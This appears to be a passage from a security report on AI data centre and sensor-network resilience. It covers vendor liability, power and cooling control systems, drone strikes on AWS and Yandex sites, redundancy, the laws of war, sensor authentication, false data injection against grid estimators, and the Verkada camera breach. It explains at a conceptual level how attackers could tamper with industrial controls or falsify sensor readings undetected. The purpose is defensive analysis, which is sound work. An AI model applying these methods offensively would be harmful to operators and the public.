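A company whose servers fail because of a vendor's mistake usually has to rely on its purchase contract. These contracts often provide only for repair or replacement, exclude lost profits and cap other damages at roughly the price paid. US law generally lets businesses agree to such limits. It also tends to bar negligence claims between companies for purely financial losses that they could have addressed in a contract. If a firmware supplier made the mistake, the company may have no direct claim against it, because the company's contract is usually with the server maker.

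A customer's loss can far exceed the vendor's liability cap. If a BMC flaw stopped a one-gigawatt site for three days, the idle time would cost about $70 million by Epoch AI's estimate. A cap based on the price of 100 servers at $300,000 each would limit recovery to $30 million, even if the fault in those servers had stopped the rest of the site.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with a claim of gross negligence, which contractual limits often do not cover. To win that claim, Delta must prove conduct much worse than an ordinary programming mistake.

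European law offers businesses little more. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can hold manufacturers liable without proof of fault. But only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property used solely for professional purposes. Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act go to public authorities, though a buyer might use a breach of the act as evidence in a contract claim.

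A large buyer can negotiate a higher cap, fixed deadlines for firmware fixes, and payments if the vendor misses those deadlines. Its position is weaker when it buys accelerators, since few other companies could fill the order.

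## How does a site survive attacks on its power, cooling or structure?

Servers stop when the electricity or cooling fails, even if their firmware is sound. An attacker can cause either failure by tampering with the building's control systems or by damaging the power or cooling equipment directly. Accidents can cause the same failures.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site on high-voltage lines. Transformers in the substation lower the voltage, and smaller ones beside each building lower it again to a few hundred volts. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to power units in the racks, which convert it to the low-voltage direct current that the chips need. If the grid fails, the UPS batteries take over within milliseconds. They often last only about five minutes, but diesel generators normally start well within that time and can run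 for as long as the operator can get fuel.

Some AI sites omit part of their backup power. Microsoft wrote in *Infinite scale* that its Fairwater site in Atlanta has no generators or UPS batteries for its GPUs, because the local grid is reliable. This saves money, and a training run can restart from a checkpoint after a rare power cut. But a grid's record of accidental failures is weak evidence of how it would withstand a deliberate attack on the substation.

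Nearly all the electricity turns into heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, pumps push coolant through metal plates on the accelerators. The coolant passes its heat to a separate water loop, which carries it to chillers, cooling towers or large fans outdoors.

If the outdoor equipment stops while the pumps keep running, the coolant warms until the chips have to shut down. A rough estimate of the time this takes is

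t = mcΔT/P

where t is the time in seconds, m is the mass of coolant in kilograms, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree (about 4.2 kilojoules for water), ΔT is the rise the chips can tolerate and P is the rack's power in kilowatts. For a 140-kilowatt rack like Microsoft's, with 100 kilograms of coolant and room for a rise of 20 degrees, t is 100 × 4.2 × 20 / 140, or 60 seconds. A 10-kilowatt rack with the same coolant would have 14 minutes.

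If the pumps stop as well, the heat stays in the metal plate and the small amount of coolant inside it. A 1-kilowatt accelerator whose plate and coolant absorb 0.4 kilojoules per degree would warm by 20 degrees in about 8 seconds.

When cooling fails, accelerators slow down and then switch themselves off before the heat destroys them, so the operator usually loses work and service rather than hardware. To avoid those losses, many operators run the pumps from UPS batteries and keep a tank of cold water to use during the minutes a chiller needs to restart. Cooling failures can still be expensive. In November 2025, one at a CyrusOne data centre near Chicago halted trading on CME Group's futures markets for about ten hours.

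### What an intruder could tamper with

Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers open the valves, set the pump speeds and start the generators. A building management system supervises them and shows staff the temperatures and alarms. Protective relays open circuit breakers when the current becomes dangerous. UPS units and cooling units have their own controllers, often with a network connection for the manufacturer.

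An intruder in these systems could stop the pumps or open the breakers, and staff would notice at once. Changes that are harder to notice may be worse. The intruder could disable the signal that starts the generators, and nobody would find out until the next test or power cut. They could also feed false readings to the control room, as the Stuxnet malware did around 2010 while it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

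Commands alone can destroy heavy equipment. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its breakers out of step with the grid. Many data centres have rows of similar generators.

The best-documented attacks of this kind have hit grids and factories, but a 2015 attack in Ukraine is close to what a data centre might face. That December, hackers broke into three electricity distributors and opened breakers through the operators' own control software, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also scheduled the uninterruptible power supplies in some control centres to shut down, and overwrote firmware in the devices that connected substations to the network. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

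### Keeping the controls apart

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, offers a method for limiting how far such an intruder can get. The operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones, then lists every connection between zones, called a conduit, and closes those that have no purpose. It gives each zone and conduit a target security level from 1, for protection against accidental or casual misuse, to 4, for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. These levels are also abbreviated SL, but they are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5. Finally, the operator compares each target with what the equipment can do and adds protection where the equipment falls short.

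A simple plan for an AI site might look like this:

| Zone | Equipment | Permitted conduits |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Breakers, relays, UPS units, generators | Readings go out; commands come only from the control room |
| Cooling | Pumps, valves, chillers | Readings go out; commands come only from the control room |
| Fire safety | Detectors, extinguishing systems, door releases | Alarms go out; no other zone can send commands |
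| Monitoring | Records and displays for office staff | Readings come in; nothing goes back |
| Vendor access | The server through which outside engineers connect | Opens to one zone at a time, for one job |

None of these zones should share a network with the offices or the AI servers. Data diodes suit the monitoring zone because they let readings out but no commands in. AI sites have a reason to weaken this separation, though. A large training job can add megawatts of heat within seconds of starting, so engineers would like the scheduling software to warn the cooling system in advance. The warning needs a conduit from the computing side, which is safer if it carries only a few numbers and the cooling controller ignores any that make no physical sense.

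Attackers also commonly get in through remote maintenance connections. Makers of chillers and generators often want a permanent connection so they can spot faults early. A careful operator keeps the connection closed until an engineer has a work order. Staff then open it for a few hours, the engineer logs in with a second factor, and the system records the session. The hackers who attacked the Ukrainian distributors used stolen passwords on remote access that had no second factor.

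Manual fallback means staff can run the pumps and breakers from local panels when they no longer trust the software. It worked in Ukraine, but staff at an AI site could not reach a valve within 60 seconds, so manual control would help them restart the servers rather than keep them running. Protection during the first minute has to be automatic and independent of the network, for example a temperature switch wired directly to a spare pump.

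Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft on AI data centres leaves operational technology to a separate effort. NIST's general guide to operational technology, SP 800-82, includes building controls, but operators still lack NIST guidance on how to connect an AI cluster to its cooling plant safely.

### Drones over Amazon's Gulf sites

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, groups its data centres into regions of at least three availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres and its own power and networking, so that a failure in one zone should not spread to the others. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran’s revenge* that a region's zones all lie within 100 kilometres of each other.

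In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. The guards, fences and cameras that stop ordinary intruders gave no protection against the drones. The strikes damaged the buildings, disrupted the power supply and impaired two of the UAE region's three zones. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region lost service.

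Drones hit AWS in Bahrain again in April. On 15 September, AWS told customers that it could not restore anything they had kept only in Bahrain or only in mec1-az2, one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies they could still reach, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Recovery in the UAE's other two zones was still incomplete, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

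AWS also admitted that the damage had exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). Customers could therefore lose their systems even if they had followed the usual advice and spread them over several zones in Bahrain.

### Three strikes on Yandex in four days

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine, along with taxis, payments, food delivery and a cloud platform with about 64,000 customers. Ukrainian drones struck its data centres in Sasovo on 8 October 2026, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely, and the Kaluga site lost several modules.

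People could not order taxis or withdraw money, and the trouble spread to companies that rented Yandex's servers. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists an airport, news websites and a glucose monitoring service for people with diabetes among those affected. Users in Kazakhstan, Armenia and Serbia also had problems.

Yandex had prepared for a smaller loss. It regularly switched off one of its six data centres and moved the work to the others, according to Meduza, which cites BBC News Russian. (Reuters counts five large sites.) After the first two strikes, Yandex arranged for rival providers to take on affected customers. After the third, its cloud platform went into emergency mode.

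An industry source expected replacement equipment to take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Service returned sooner, partly because Yandex opened new availability zones in October and November. The company restored its main cloud services by 23 October and declared the emergency over as of 19 November, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026).

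After Ukraine attacked its sites, Yandex could not recover 2.84 percent of its cloud customers' data. Customers who had used its backup service lost nothing, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Before the strikes, customers had to turn on backups themselves. Yandex now turns them on by default for each new virtual machine, though customers can decline. The three supercomputers it uses to train AI models were at the attacked sites, but ServerNews reports that they were not damaged.

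### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea lost government data in an accidental fire in 2025. The National Information Resources Service in Daejeon hosts many of the government's computer systems. On the evening of 26 September, workers there were moving lithium-ion UPS batteries out of a fifth-floor server room when one caught fire. Firefighters needed about 22 hours to extinguish the blaze completely. Such batteries can reignite after the flames are out because damaged cells keep producing heat.

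The fire and the precautionary shutdown that followed took down 709 government systems, according to a later count by the interior ministry. Post office banking, mobile identity cards and many other public services stopped. Some systems came back within days, but full recovery took months.

The worst loss was G-Drive, an online storage service where about 125,000 civil servants kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes, all in Daejeon. Officials said the system was too large and too slow to have an off-site backup. Formally approved documents survived in a separate system, but drafts and working papers were lost.

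The explanation is weak because copying 858 terabytes over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes about 79 days, and after that only new and changed files need to be copied. The ministry could also have sent the first copy on drives.

The Daejeon fire broke out while workers were moving batteries away from servers, partly for safety. In 2022, a battery fire at a data centre in Pangyo had knocked out Kakao, the country's dominant messaging service, for days, and officials had since wanted batteries and servers kept apart.

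### Why the spare sites were not enough

Redundancy means having more equipment than the work requires, so that some of it can fail. It works well when failures are independent. Suppose each of three availability zones has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year, and the service survives the loss of one. The chance of losing two or more is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

where p is the chance of losing one zone. With p at 0.01, the result is about 0.03 percent, or once in roughly 3,400 years.

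A single event, such as a war, an earthquake or a regional grid failure, can disable at least two zones together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a 0.5 percent yearly chance of such an event raises the total to about 0.53 percent, nearly 18 times the chance without it.

| Assumptions | Yearly chance of losing two or more zones |
|---|---|
| Each zone 1%, no regional event | 0.03% |
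| Each zone 1%, regional event 0.5% | 0.53% |
| Each zone 0.5%, regional event 0.5% | 0.51% |
| Each zone 1%, regional event 0.25% | 0.28% |

When a regional event is possible, making every zone twice as reliable barely changes the total chance of failure, while halving the chance of the regional event nearly halves it. An operator in a dangerous area therefore gains little from adding another generator to each building.

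The figures are illustrative, and they are too optimistic for wartime. Unlike a storm, an attacker can choose targets, and one who knows that a service can survive the loss of one zone has a reason to hit two. Each time Ukraine struck another Yandex site, the company was still dealing with the previous attack.

Spare capacity can also run out while some sites are still standing. If a company has six equal data centres, each 75 percent full, and loses one, the other five can take over its work by running at 90 percent. If it loses two, the remaining four would have to run at 113 percent. If it loses three, the rest would have to run at 150 percent, so a third of the work has to stop. To survive three losses without stopping any work, the company would have to keep every site half empty. Drills that switch off one site, like those at Yandex, don't test whether the company can handle losing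 several.

### Copies in a distant place

If a service has a complete second region with the same 0.53 percent risk, and no single event can strike both, the chance of losing both in a year is about 1 in 36,000. The last condition is hard to meet. The UAE and Bahrain are separate AWS regions, but the same war reached both, and a customer whose only two copies were in mec1-az2 and Bahrain would have lost both.

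Distance makes systems slower. Light in a fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message between zones 100 kilometres apart takes about a millisecond there and back. A bank can wait that long for a second zone to confirm each payment. At 3,000 kilometres, the wait is 30 milliseconds or more for every change. Most companies therefore let the distant copy lag and accept that a disaster will destroy the last few seconds or minutes of data.

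A training run can tolerate a longer lag. A 2-terabyte checkpoint takes about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, so a developer could send one off-site every hour. Losing an hour of work would waste about $1 million, based on Epoch AI's estimated cost for a one-gigawatt site.

Every extra copy of the weights is another target for theft, so a distant backup would need the same protection as the original, with its decryption keys stored elsewhere. The SL5 draft's cap on outgoing data would also rule out hourly copies over a network. A developer working under it would have to send backups by courier and could lose a day or more of training in an attack.

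Some countries legally require banks and public bodies to keep certain data within their borders, which in a country as small as Bahrain means copies can't be stored far apart. Estonia solved this problem by keeping copies of state data in Luxembourg, under a treaty that gives the facility protections similar to an embassy's. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to allow government data to be stored abroad. It then moved much of that data out of the country, some of it on portable storage devices from AWS.

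A backup restores data but not the computers needed to use it. Justin Copie, head of the technology company Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. A developer whose cluster burns down may have an intact checkpoint and still wait months for accelerators. Duplicating a whole site would roughly double its cost, so it is more realistic to reserve a smaller amount of capacity elsewhere for the most important services. Companies also need to practise restoring from their backups, since an untested copy may be incomplete.

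### Dispersal, concrete and air defence

Splitting computing across several smaller sites forces an attacker to hit more targets. This suits services that answer users' questions, because each request can go to any site with a copy of the model. It suits training less well, since the accelerators in a training run constantly exchange data. The largest projects are instead concentrating computing at single sites. The Stargate UAE campus was originally to cover ten square miles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Officials have been reviewing the plan since the Iranian strikes and are considering underground data centres, Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

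Burying the servers would protect them from most drones, but their heat would still have to reach the surface. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, said that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. The cheaper kinds of hardening therefore start with outdoor equipment. They include walls between transformers, screens over the cooling equipment, and spare units placed far enough apart that one explosion cannot destroy them all. Some Russian operators have begun strengthening defences around this equipment, and The Insider reports that customers will probably pay for it through higher prices. Inside the building, fire-resistant walls between batteries and servers would protect against both attacks and accidents like the one in Daejeon.

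On 14 October, drones hit a data centre in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The bank reported no disruption, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Russian commentators saw this as proof that protection works, but the bank may have had little running there to disrupt. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction, and its planned supercomputer is not due to start work until 2027.

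Air defence is harder for a company to arrange. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that companies expanding in the Middle East might need missile defence for their data centres. In most countries only the state may shoot down aircraft, including drones. A modern interceptor missile can cost millions of dollars and an attack drone tens of thousands, so an attacker can try to exhaust the defence. Guns and jammers are cheaper but cover a small area, and jammers do little against a drone that steers without radio signals. A military air-defence unit beside the site is itself a lawful target.

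Distant, tested backups have the strongest evidence. They saved the data of most AWS customers and of every Yandex customer who used the company's backup service, and they would have saved the data on G-Drive. Hardening can make a site fail less often, but these cases offer little evidence of how much less. Air defence depends on government decisions, including who should pay for it.

### Who paid

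Customers lost data and business that nobody could refund, and many had to rebuild their systems in another region. On 11 October, Yandex changed its user agreement to classify drone and missile attacks as force majeure, an event outside its control for which it is not liable. Customers might dispute whether the change covers the two earlier strikes, although under Russian law force majeure can excuse a business even if its contract does not mention it. They might also dispute whether a drone attack was unforeseeable in the war's fifth year.

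The providers paid to repair their sites and gave up some revenue. Yandex charged nothing for cloud services in October, and AWS had also waived charges after the strikes in the Gulf, according to ServerNews. Yandex also withdrew its 2026 financial forecast, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026). A free month helps a customer with a large bill, but the amount waived is unrelated to the value of the lost data. Even without force majeure, liability caps would usually have kept compensation far below the loss.

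Insurers probably paid for little of the damage in the Gulf and Russia unless the companies had bought separate war cover. Ordinary property policies exclude war because one conflict can destroy many insured buildings at once. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the cost of war cover has risen in the Gulf. A customer's policy against lost business normally has a similar exclusion. It may also pay only if the customer's own premises were physically damaged, which would not have been the case for a cloud customer. Neither AWS nor Yandex has published the terms of its insurance.

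The war exclusion is less clear when a state attacks through software. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion for damage from NotPetya, malware that the US government attributed to Russia's military. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court held that the war exclusion in Merck's property policies did not cover the NotPetya attack, and the remaining insurers later settled. Since March 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from the most severe state-backed attacks. If a state wrecked a site's generators by remote command, the operator might therefore have to dispute the claim with both its property insurer and its cyber insurer.

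In Daejeon, the South Korean state was both the operator and the main customer, so taxpayers bore most of the cost. The attacking states have paid nothing in the other two cases. A state that attacks unlawfully owes reparations under international law, but victims can rarely sue it in another country's courts.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, forces may attack only military objectives. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives the usual definition, which covers an object that makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A building can meet this definition even if it is privately owned and has civilian customers. Iran and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely treat the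 definition as binding on all states.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Kahn reports that the military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. It is not known whether the strikes affected any of that work. This matters because the test applies to the building attacked, not the company as a whole, so a military program running in Virginia would not make a data centre in Bahrain a lawful target.

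Ukraine described its strikes as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Both countries have joined the protocol, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation alone would not justify the strikes. Ukraine would have to point to a current or planned military use of the sites. Their value to Russia's economy or its AI industry would not be enough on most readings, though the United States takes a broader view, which allows attacks on some economic targets that sustain a war.

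Even when a data centre is a military objective, an attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. Deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property count as harm. Lawyers disagree about whether indirect effects count, such as a glucose monitor that stops sending readings because its server is down. They also disagree about whether data is protected. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an "object" and so lacks the protection that civilian property has. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns that this view would leave tax records, medical files and bank accounts exposed.

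States also have a duty to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. For a cloud provider, this would mean putting military work in separate buildings, which costs more than sharing and makes it easier for an enemy to identify targets. In a shared region, civilian customers normally cannot find out whether military software is running in the same hall as theirs.

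## What protections does a sensor network need?

A data centre has guards and locked doors, but many of the sensors that supply it with data stand in the open and may go uninspected for months. Many also have too little memory and energy to run the security software used on servers.

| Device | Where it stands | Power and working life | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security camera | On a wall above a street or in a hospital ward | Mains power, often five to ten years | A shop or hospital owns it, a contractor installs it, and the maker may store the video |
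| Temperature or vibration sensor | On a pump in an unstaffed building | Battery, often five to ten years | A water company owns it, and a maintenance firm fits it and changes the battery |
| River or weather monitor | On a remote bank or an airfield | Solar panel or mains power, often more than ten years | A public agency owns it, and a contractor cleans and calibrates it |

Suppose a sensor's 2,400-milliamp-hour battery has to last ten years, and its radio draws 40 milliamps for one second per message. The battery could power about 59 messages a day if the sensor did nothing else. Longer messages use more energy, so every byte added for security leaves less energy for sending readings.

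A sensor may also outlast its maker's support. The Cyber Resilience Act's minimum of five years of free updates could cover only half of a ten-year working life. When several companies handle one device, each may assume that another has changed the password.

### One reading, from pump to model

Suppose a water company uses an AI model to predict pump failures, and a sensor measures one pump's bearing at 62 degrees Celsius. The sensor is in a sealed case with a switch that records any opening. An inspector can check a numbered seal on the outside to see whether someone has forced the lid. Neither the switch nor the seal would reveal that someone had heated the bearing from outside.

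When the sensor starts, its chip runs only firmware signed by the maker. As with servers, this secure start-up does not detect flaws in genuine firmware.

The sensor identifies itself with its own secret key, ideally stored in a chip that makes the key hard to extract. If every sensor shared one key, a thief who extracted it from one sensor could impersonate them all. The company also has to record which key belongs to which pump. If a technician moves the sensor without updating the record, the company will attribute its readings to the wrong pump.

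The sensor then encrypts the reading and adds a short authentication code computed from the message and the key. If anyone changes a digit in transit, the code will no longer match. The message also contains the time and a running number, because an attacker could otherwise record a day of normal readings and replay them while the bearing overheats. A cheap clock can drift by ten minutes a year, so the gateway regularly corrects the sensor's clock and records when each message arrives by its own.

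Digital signatures would let anyone check a reading without holding the sensor's secret key, but they are much longer than short authentication codes. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data. The smallest signature under ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, is 2,420 bytes, more than 100 times the size of a 20-byte reading. Many low-power radio networks allow only a couple of hundred bytes per message. It is more practical for the gateway, which usually has mains power, to check the short codes and sign thousands of readings at once. Someone who controls the gateway could then alter readings before signing them, unless the data centre can also check the original codes.

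The gateway accepts messages only from sensors it knows, and only if the message's running number is higher than the last one. It also checks whether the value is physically possible. A bearing temperature of 5,000 degrees is implausible, for example, and a heavy bearing can't cool by 40 degrees in a second. The NSA recommends removing suspicious data before training. For a model that predicts failures, this could backfire, because a strange reading may be the first sign of a fault. It is safer to flag such readings and let an engineer decide whether to remove them.

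The gateway sends the reading to the data centre. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends pushing data out of the control network in this way, so that the AI system needs no permanent access to the pumps. The one-way connections for building controls follow the same principle. Under zero trust, the sensor's key should also allow it only to send readings.

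At the data centre, the storage system records the reading's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. A useful record includes the sensor's identity, its firmware version, the date of its last calibration and the unit of measurement. The NSA wants this record to be signed and append-only, so that a correction adds a new entry without replacing the old one. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the operator should stop and audit the database. If the company later learns that one sensor was faulty from March to June, it can use the record to find the affected readings and retrain the model without them.

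Sensor readings may also need to stay secret. CISA warns that temperatures, pressures and flow rates can reveal an organisation's activities, and that a model trained on them may retain this information for much longer than organisations normally keep the readings.

### A genuine message with a false temperature

Encryption and the authentication code protect a reading only after the sensor has made its measurement. If someone holds a flame under a thermometer, the device will encrypt and authenticate the wrong temperature. Provenance records have the same limit. According to NSA's guidance, they cannot show on their own whether content is "true".

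This appears to have happened at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, where the national weather agency, Météo-France, has an automatic station. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the temperature it recorded rose sharply and quickly fell again, DL News reported. Users of the betting site Polymarket had bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris. One who had bet on 22 degrees on 15 April won $21,398, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

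Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police after its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The agency told DL News that it had made "physical findings" on one of its instruments. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) raised the possibility that someone had used a hair dryer or a lighter, but the agency would not discuss the method. If someone did heat the instrument, better encryption would not have prevented it.

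The station's owner filed the complaint, and the news reports mention no action against the instrument's maker or installer. The Inquirer reports that the temperature at the airport rose higher than anywhere else in Paris, so comparing it with readings from other stations could have raised an alarm the same evening.

### Four thermometers, one of them wrong

Suppose four thermometers measure the water in one tank, and each is accurate to within one degree when it works. Each reading then gives an interval that should contain the true temperature. The four intervals are [20, 22], [21, 23], [20.5, 22.5] and [35, 37]. If at most one thermometer is faulty, at least three are right, so the true temperature lies in [21, 22], the only range where at least three intervals overlap.

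The computer scientist Keith Marzullo published a general method for tolerating faulty sensors in 1990. Each sensor reports an interval of possible values, and if at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value lies within at least n − f of those intervals. Fewer than half of the sensors can be faulty, so an operator needs at least three sensors to tolerate one fault, five to tolerate two, and 2f + 1 to tolerate f. Four sensors still tolerate only one fault, because if two show about 21 degrees and two show about 36, the operator cannot tell from the readings which pair is right.

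The table shows what happens if the true temperature is 21.6 degrees and the operator assumes at most one fault.

| Intervals from working sensors | False intervals | Where at least three overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [20, 22], [21, 23], [20.5, 22.5] | [35, 37] | [21, 22] | Correct |
| [20, 22], [21, 23], [20.5, 22.5] | [21.8, 23.8] | [21, 22.5] | Correct but less precise |
| [20, 22], [21, 23] | [35, 37], [35, 37] | Nowhere | The operator knows that something is wrong |
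| [20, 22], [21, 23] | [22.5, 24.5], [22.5, 24.5] | [22.5, 23] | Wrong, with no warning |

An attacker who controls two of the four sensors therefore does best when the false readings are only modestly wrong. In the last row, the false readings overlap with one genuine interval, and together these three outvote the other genuine interval.

Extra sensors, like extra availability zones, give little protection against a common-cause failure, such as a firmware flaw they all share or a captured gateway they all report through. The sensors also have to measure the same thing for comparisons between them to be reliable. Weather stations several kilometres apart often naturally differ by a degree or two, so comparing them would catch a large spike but might miss a small one.

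### False readings that fit together

Sensors in a large network usually measure different but physically related quantities. In a power grid, for example, the flow on one line depends on conditions at both ends. Grid operators combine thousands of meter readings to estimate the state of the whole network, and they use mismatches between the readings and the estimate to find bad meters.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can defeat this check. They used the standard simplified model

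z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities the operator wants to know, H is a table of numbers (a matrix) describing how those quantities determine each reading, and e is the measurement error. The operator calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. The remaining mismatch, z − Hx̂, is the residual, and an alarm sounds if it is too large.

Now suppose the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any error the attacker chooses. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

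(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The added terms cancel, so the residual does not change. The operator's estimate is now wrong by c, but the alarm does not go off.

Two equally accurate thermometers in one room are a small example of this. The only unknown is the temperature, and H is a column of two ones.

| Readings | Estimated temperature | Mismatch of each thermometer | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
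| 20.1 and 19.9 | 20.0 | +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.14 |
| 25.1 and 19.9 (one raised by 5) | 22.5 | +2.6 and −2.6 | 3.68 |
| 25.1 and 24.9 (both raised by 5) | 25.0 | +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.14 |

An attacker can falsify data about one part of a power grid without controlling every meter, because each meter depends on only a small part of the network. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and found that an attacker usually had to control only 10 of them to introduce a chosen error into one of the estimated quantities.

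The attack is still difficult. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker needs the grid's current layout, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres. Many meters are in protected substations, and experienced staff might notice something odd. The researchers' simplified model is also less accurate for large grids.

Xiao and Weng (2026) found in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that residual checks can also fail in the fuller, nonlinear model of a grid, whenever the false readings match a condition the grid could really be in. This limit does not depend on how much the attacker knows about the equations. An attacker could produce consistent readings without any mathematics by replaying yesterday's genuine readings from every meter, though time stamps and sequence numbers should expose the replay.

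An operator can respond by protecting a few sensors very well. In the thermometer example, protecting one is enough, because an attacker who can raise only the other by 5 degrees leaves a large mismatch. Grids need more protected meters, and Liu and colleagues cite later work that calculates the minimum number. If the budget is limited, strongly protecting a few carefully chosen sensors seems better than putting a slightly stronger seal on every device.

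### Wear or sabotage?

Sensors can also go wrong without an attack, such as when dirt collects on a lens or a thermometer slowly loses its calibration. NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be deliberate.

The rule is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but it has exceptions. Replacing a worn sensor may cause a sudden jump, and so may a software update that switches from miles to kilometres. An attacker who adds a hundredth of a degree each day will shift the reading by 3.65 degrees in a year. If the model is regularly retrained on recent data, it may learn to treat the false level as normal. Regularly comparing the sensor with a separate reference instrument would catch both this gradual tampering and ordinary wear.

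CISA's guidance on AI in industrial control systems, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025, builds on NSA's guidance. CISA advises companies to train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For example, an engineer can touch a pump casing to check whether a bearing is hotter than the reported temperature. CISA also wants any process that uses AI to be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control.

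### What a secure device should be able to do

Buyers can check a device against a widely cited US baseline before installing it. *IoT Device Cybersecurity Capability Core Baseline* (NISTIR 8259A; Fagan, Megas et al., 2020) lists six capabilities for internet of things (IoT) devices, which are everyday and industrial devices with a network connection. A device should have a unique identity, let only authorised people change its settings, protect its data, restrict access to its interfaces, accept secure updates and report on its own security.

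The European baseline is EN 303 645, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), from the standards body ETSI. It forbids universal default passwords and requires makers to give the public a way to report flaws and to publish how long they will provide updates. It recommends secure start-up but does not require it. The standard was written for consumer products, so it applies to a home camera but not to a sensor designed for a factory pump.

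Both baselines would rule out many badly made devices, but neither can show that a reading is true.

A device may also depend on an app and on servers that its maker runs. NIST (2026) has revised IR 8259, its companion guide for manufacturers, to cover the whole product, including maintenance, support and end of life. The wider scope makes sense because the best-known breach of a camera network began on the maker's servers. A separate NIST draft, SP 800-213 Revision 1, helps US federal agencies decide what to require of the connected products they buy.

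### The Verkada breach

Verkada, a Californian company, sells security cameras that customers manage through its website. On 8 March 2021, an intruder used a flaw in its customer support server to take over an account with "Super Admin" privileges, which support staff used to help customers. The account gave the intruder access to more than 150,000 live cameras. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), the intruder watched patients in psychiatric hospitals, children at play and prisoners in their cells. The intruder also ran commands on cameras and used Verkada's tool for finding people in footage. Verkada learned of the breach when a news outlet asked for comment.

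The intruder viewed far fewer cameras than they could have reached. Verkada's *Summary* of the incident reports that the intruder saw footage from 97 of the company's roughly 6,000 customers at the time. According to the complaint, which cites Verkada's investigation, the intruder viewed thousands of cameras, some for more than 90 minutes.

Verkada had warning signs before its cameras were breached in March 2021. In December 2020, someone installed malware on a server used to build camera firmware, and Verkada found out only when its cloud provider, AWS, noticed more than two weeks later. Investigators could not establish whether the intruder had taken any data, because the company had not kept adequate logs. A consultant reported further serious gaps in February 2021.

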